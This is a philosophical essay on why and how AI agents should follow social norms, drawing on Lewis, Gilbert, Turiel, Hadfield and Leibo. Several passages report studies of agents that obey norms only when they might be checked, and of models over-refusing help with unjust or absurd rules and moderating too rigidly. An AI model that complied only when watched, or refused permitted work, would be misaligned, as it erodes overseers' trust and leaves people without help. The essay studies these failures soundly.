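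An agent also has to keep different standards apart. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good, while people in its data mostly did not. People gave an ungrammatical sentence about sheltering refugees an average of 5.83 for morality and −4.66 for grammar, and a well-written sentence about taking the elevator 1.10 for morality and 9.57 for grammar. A model that rated sheltering refugees as less moral because the sentence was ungrammatical would be treating a breach of convention as a moral fault.

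### Where a reason could come from

The simplest reason for an artificial agent to follow a convention is that doing so helps it coordinate with others. A self-driving car whose goal is to avoid collisions has the same reason as any human driver to keep to the usual side of the road. This reason doesn't depend on respect for custom, and it disappears if everyone else changes sides.

Suppose Maria's agent books tables at several restaurants, and the norm is to cancel the ones she won't use. Holding the spare tables is worth £5 to her, but if everyone did it, restaurants would raise their prices and each visit would cost her £10 more. She would rather everyone cancelled than nobody did. But whatever others do, she is £5 better off if her own agent doesn't cancel, so the norm is not a convention in Lewis's sense, which people want to follow as long as others do. The calculation changes if copies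 of one model make most of the city's bookings, because their behaviour may be enough to raise prices. A developer who decides how all the copies behave then has a reason to make them cancel, although a single agent acting only for Maria has none.

Margaret Gilbert objected that Lewis leaves out what people may demand of one another, and her account offers a second source of reasons to comply. She holds that people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and that none of them can then withdraw alone. An agent can write "we'll keep to this", remember that it did and respond to complaints. But if this creates a real joint commitment between the agent and the restaurant, the restaurant also owes the agent something, which the agent could demand or waive. It seems more natural to say that Maria is the party to the commitment and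 the agent acts for her, as a human assistant would.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that society confers to assign accountability and organise obligations, rather than a property to be discovered. On that view, an agent can't become a party just by declaring itself one, but people could make it one. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) suspects that the law will eventually grant agents personhood, as it did corporations, because suing an agent directly would be easier than tracing whoever released it. She stresses that this has nothing to do with sentience. Legal personhood would determine whom the restaurant can sue, but not whether the agent has committed itself in the way Gilbert describes.

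Fairness is a more promising source. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who accept the benefits of a practice should do their share to keep it going. Restaurants can take bookings without a deposit because most customers cancel when their plans change, and Maria benefits from this. Robert Nozick objected that people can't create obligations for others by giving them benefits they didn't ask for, but Maria chose to use the booking system. The benefit goes to her rather than her agent, so the duty to do one's share is hers. The restaurant also relies on the booking and turns other diners away, which is a reason to comply that doesn't depend on who benefits.

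*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests how an agent could use such reasons without working them out every time. The paper treats many rules as stored answers to questions such as what would happen if everyone acted this way, or what the people affected would agree to if they bargained. "Cancel tables you won't use" is a good stored answer as long as empty tables cost restaurants money. If one restaurant fills every empty table from a queue and asks customers not to bother cancelling, the agent should notice that the reason for the rule doesn't apply there.

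The last candidate is an instruction from the developer. A contract and a salary may give an employee a reason to follow a manager's instructions, but an AI agent has neither. The developer's authority over the product may still explain why the agent should normally obey, much as Maria's authority over her evening explains why the agent should book where she likes. But an instruction to hold three tables everywhere would not make doing so fair to the restaurants.

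Training an agent to follow instructions may not make it accept the norm either. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training by scoring behaviour selects for compliance that depends on being evaluated. If every test involves checking, an agent that always cancels will get the same score as one that cancels only when someone might check. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that an agent can consider a rule without being governed by it. A norm is supposed to exclude certain considerations, so the gain from completing a task, such as closing a deal, can't justify a breach. An agent that weighs Maria's £5 against the chance of discovery is still treating that gain as a possible reason to break the norm.

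This argument shows that scores alone can't distinguish the two agents, but not which kind a particular training run will produce. An agent might learn always to cancel because that is simpler than working out who is watching. The remedy in *Norms at a Price* is sensible in either case. Developers should design the system so that the agent can't take clearly forbidden options, and leave only the debatable cases to its dispositions and to human oversight. For example, a booking service could refuse to give one customer two tables at the same hour.

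The best reasons for Maria's agent to cancel concern the restaurants and Maria's obligations to them. These reasons apply to the agent as her representative, whether or not it could have obligations of its own, and its developer has reason to make it act on them.

### Whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it

Some norms seem to depend entirely on an authority or a custom, while others do not. From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues studied how children tell them apart. The researchers described a child hitting another, or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asked whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even young children tended to say the pyjamas would then be fine but the hitting would still be wrong.

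Psychologists in this tradition hold that four features go together. They think people judge a *moral* violation to be wrong whatever an authority says, wrong at other times and places, more serious than a conventional one, and wrong because it harms someone or violates their rights. People judge a merely *conventional* violation to be less serious, and wrong only when and where an authority or rule forbids it, for reasons other than harm or rights. The pattern extends to some religious rules. Amish and Mennonite children whom Larry Nucci interviewed generally said that working on Sunday would be all right if God had made no rule against it, but that hitting would still be wrong without such a rule.

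Critics doubt that the four features form two distinct clusters. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his water glass before drinking from it. This harms nobody, yet people tended to say it would be wrong even if the host allowed it, apparently because it is disgusting. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) found a problem with harmful acts too. When they described an officer whipping a sailor, many more people accepted the whipping if it took place three hundred years ago than if it took place now.

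These results count against a simple division in people's minds, but it is still useful to ask whether an authority could change a norm. If the restaurants announced that nobody needs to cancel, not cancelling would stop being inconsiderate, but announcing that waiters may hit customers would not make hitting them acceptable.

Researchers have hardly tested whether language models distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) comes closest. It includes both moral and conventional transgressions, but it measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model would change its verdict if an authority permitted the act. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reviews about twenty papers and describes no test of this either. A related 2022 benchmark tests whether models know when to make an exception to a rule.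 The models relied heavily on literal rules and on particular words.

MINT Lab also describes a 2025 experiment in which models generally outperformed ordinary people on standard ethical stories, but several did significantly worse than people when the experimenters buried the morally important details among irrelevant ones. Most of the models in the review are now old, and Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that a current model will almost always give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would. That may well be true, but a sensible answer to "Is it wrong to hit a classmate?" doesn't show whether the model treats the wrongness as depending on the school rules. A direct test would change only who permits the act and include cases like the spitting guest, where people's answers don't follow the simple pattern.

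### Hadfield's living system of norms

Developers usually try to align an AI system by training it on people's preferences or by writing down principles for it to follow. Hadfield thinks both methods treat norms as a fixed list, when norms are the result of a continuing social process. Her example is mask-wearing during Covid. What counted as acceptable kept changing, so a system trained on what people thought in one month would soon have been wrong. Even a stable principle such as due process has little definite content without courts to decide what it requires.

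Hadfield compares a robot with a human worker who earns a dollar for each box he carries across a room. If a vase appears in the way, a robot whose only goal is to move boxes knocks it over. The worker walks around it because he can imagine losing his job or looking like an idiot. His contract doesn't cover vases, but the surrounding norms fill the gap. Hadfield wants AI agents to be able to fill such gaps in any community they enter.

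The theory that Hadfield and colleagues use is unusual in starting with punishment instead of compliance. It holds that a group has a stable order when its members punish the same behaviour, where punishment includes criticism and refusing to do business. Members can coordinate their punishment if they share a *classification institution*, meaning any process that settles what is acceptable, from a supreme court to talk around a fire. If people can predict what others will punish, even selfish people have a reason to avoid that behaviour.

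Human institutions may be too slow or too hard for AI agents to consult, so the essay proposes new ones. A *model specification institution* would bring together citizens or experts chosen by its community rather than by an AI company. They would write standards, produce example judgments for training and answer agents' questions in real time. Suppose a local politician messages a retailer's purchasing agent, urging it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A trade association's institution might already have ruled that members' agents must ignore such pressure. If the case were unclear, the agent could put it to a human jury or get a prediction of what a jury would decide.

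Hadfield and colleagues also want agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to trade with a company that ignores court orders. Otherwise, as AI agents replace human trading partners, companies would have less to lose by breaking the law.

Some norms an agent should learn have no obvious purpose. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Hadfield studied what they called *silly rules*, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Many rules about dress are examples. They found that silly rules can help keep a group stable, because they show members whether the group still enforces its rules. If someone in the group steals once a year but breaks the dress code every week, a newcomer gets about 50 times as many chances to see how people react to a dress code violation as to a theft. An agent that dropped every silly rule to save effort would remove this evidence. This is a reason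 to be careful about dropping silly rules, but a weaker one when a rule is burdensome or humiliating to follow.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) tested whether language models can pick up silly rules. Two AI agents discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B. The two agents followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and answered only "No response." if the newcomer didn't follow it. The study used 48 norms, all unlikely to appear in training data. When the newcomer followed them, it got help that improved its accuracy.

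Newcomers that could only look back at past discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even with a much stronger model. They did better with an extra component that inferred the norm and edited their messages to fit it. When Wynn and colleagues gave the established agents habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied those too. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component's description of the norm also included a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements.

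The researchers next limited messages to 200 words and made the habits more laborious, for example writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying takes more effort. The models did not become more selective, and when the strongest one ran with the extra component, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. A newcomer could have separated the norm from the habits by leaving out one feature at a time and seeing whether the rest of the group still answered. Today's models can predict Americans' manners very well, so the failure seems to lie in working out an unfamiliar group's rules from its reactions, which is the ability Hadfield's proposal most depends on.

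### Appropriateness in place of alignment

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues also reject the idea of a single set of values for AI. They argue that societies hold together by managing conflict among members who continue to want different things. What a system should do depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a customer-service bot, even if both run on the same model.

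Their definitions build on Millikan's account of convention, which relies on precedent. A *sanction* is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A behaviour is *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, and that pattern holds generally among strangers. Friends can change what is appropriate between them, for instance by taking turns to pay for dinner, but no individual acting alone can change the norms for strangers.

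Hadfield's theory assumes that agents pursue their own interests and avoid punishment. Leibo and colleagues instead suppose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model does. A person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The answer is usually automatic, and tastes and preferences come from experience and culture. If so, a language model that has learned from human culture may need less instruction than engineers once feared. Its training already reflects that a cleaner can throw away a stray sweet wrapper but should keep a stray phone, so a developer can tell it to act as a human cleaner would.

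This is a plausible account of why people usually comply, but it doesn't show that they have a good reason to. If most agents in Maria's city kept their spare tables, an agent that asked "What does an agent such as I do?" would get the wrong answer about what to do.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* extends the idea to reasoning. *Epistemic norms* are a community's standards for what counts as evidence or a good argument, and being rational means meeting the standards of one's setting. This would explain why some disciplines prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative. On this view, even what people call objective knowledge comes from these norms, although the non-human world provides feedback on them.

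### Unjust norms, rival communities and truth

Both proposals risk making AI systems defer to unjust norms. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. When someone asked Hadfield about communities with terrible values, she answered, "that's the human problem", and said it would be undemocratic for researchers to choose the good values. But an agent that learned the norms of a segregated American town in the 1950s would have learned to turn Black customers away, and perhaps to boycott shopkeepers who served them. Hadfield and colleagues mention the end of such discrimination as an example of a legal order adapting. It ended partly because people broke the old rules and others refused to punish the rule-breakers, and agents that reliably helped with enforcement would have made that change harder.

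Their essay partly answers this. It concerns democracies, whose institutions should reflect everyone's equal worth. They praise employers who resist unlawful government orders, and they want agents to distinguish deliberately contesting a norm from simply failing to follow it. These are good safeguards, but they mean that the agent brings the value of equal worth to a community instead of learning it there. It would be better to say so openly, since the segregated town also had courts and elections.

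Current models show the danger of too much deference. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model versions from seven families for help getting round rules that were absurd, deeply unjust, imposed by an illegitimate authority or subject to justified exceptions. They refused 75.4 per cent of the time, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a related failure, in which AI moderators enforce a ban on slurs so rigidly that they remove members of a minority who have reclaimed one.

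An agent may also belong to several communities that disagree. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four AI assistants with the most popular advice on 11,565 posts in a Reddit relationship forum. Where users strongly agreed that a post involved abuse or a threat to safety, the assistants recommended leaving about half as often as the users did. The forum's norms favour telling people plainly to leave, whereas the assistants tended to hedge and sound like therapists. The assistants aren't necessarily wrong to differ from the forum, because its users hear only one side of each story. But in cases of real danger, a developer can't justify the assistants' caution just by saying that it is the usual tone for an assistant.

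*Cultural Compass* (2026) helps with some apparent conflicts by separating norms that apply to the user from norms that apply to the model. An assistant can advise a traveller to address a host formally without being formal with the traveller. Within a country, the law can decide which community's norms prevail. Hadfield and colleagues note that American law allows a religious group to shun members who dress immodestly but not to physically abuse children. But on land that India and China both claim, an agent would have to say whose rules it was following.

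The hardest objection is that truth need not vary just because standards of justification do. A criminal court may exclude a recording because the police obtained it illegally, and then acquit the defendant. The acquittal is an institutional fact and is fully justified by the court's standards, but the recording may show that the defendant took the money. An agent that treated facts as whatever a community's standards support could not describe this case.

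*Alignment is social*, the ICML abstract of an earlier version of Hadfield's talk, proposes training models to give justifications for their behaviour that do well in social debate. Such training might produce better reasons, but it could also reward justifications that fit what the audience already believes. Developers would need to check some of the winning justifications against evidence the audience hasn't seen.

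An agent can respect a community's norms about what to say without adopting the community's beliefs. An assistant writing a eulogy may leave out the thefts a court acquitted the dead man of. If his former employer later asks where the missing money went, the assistant should not say that he never took it.
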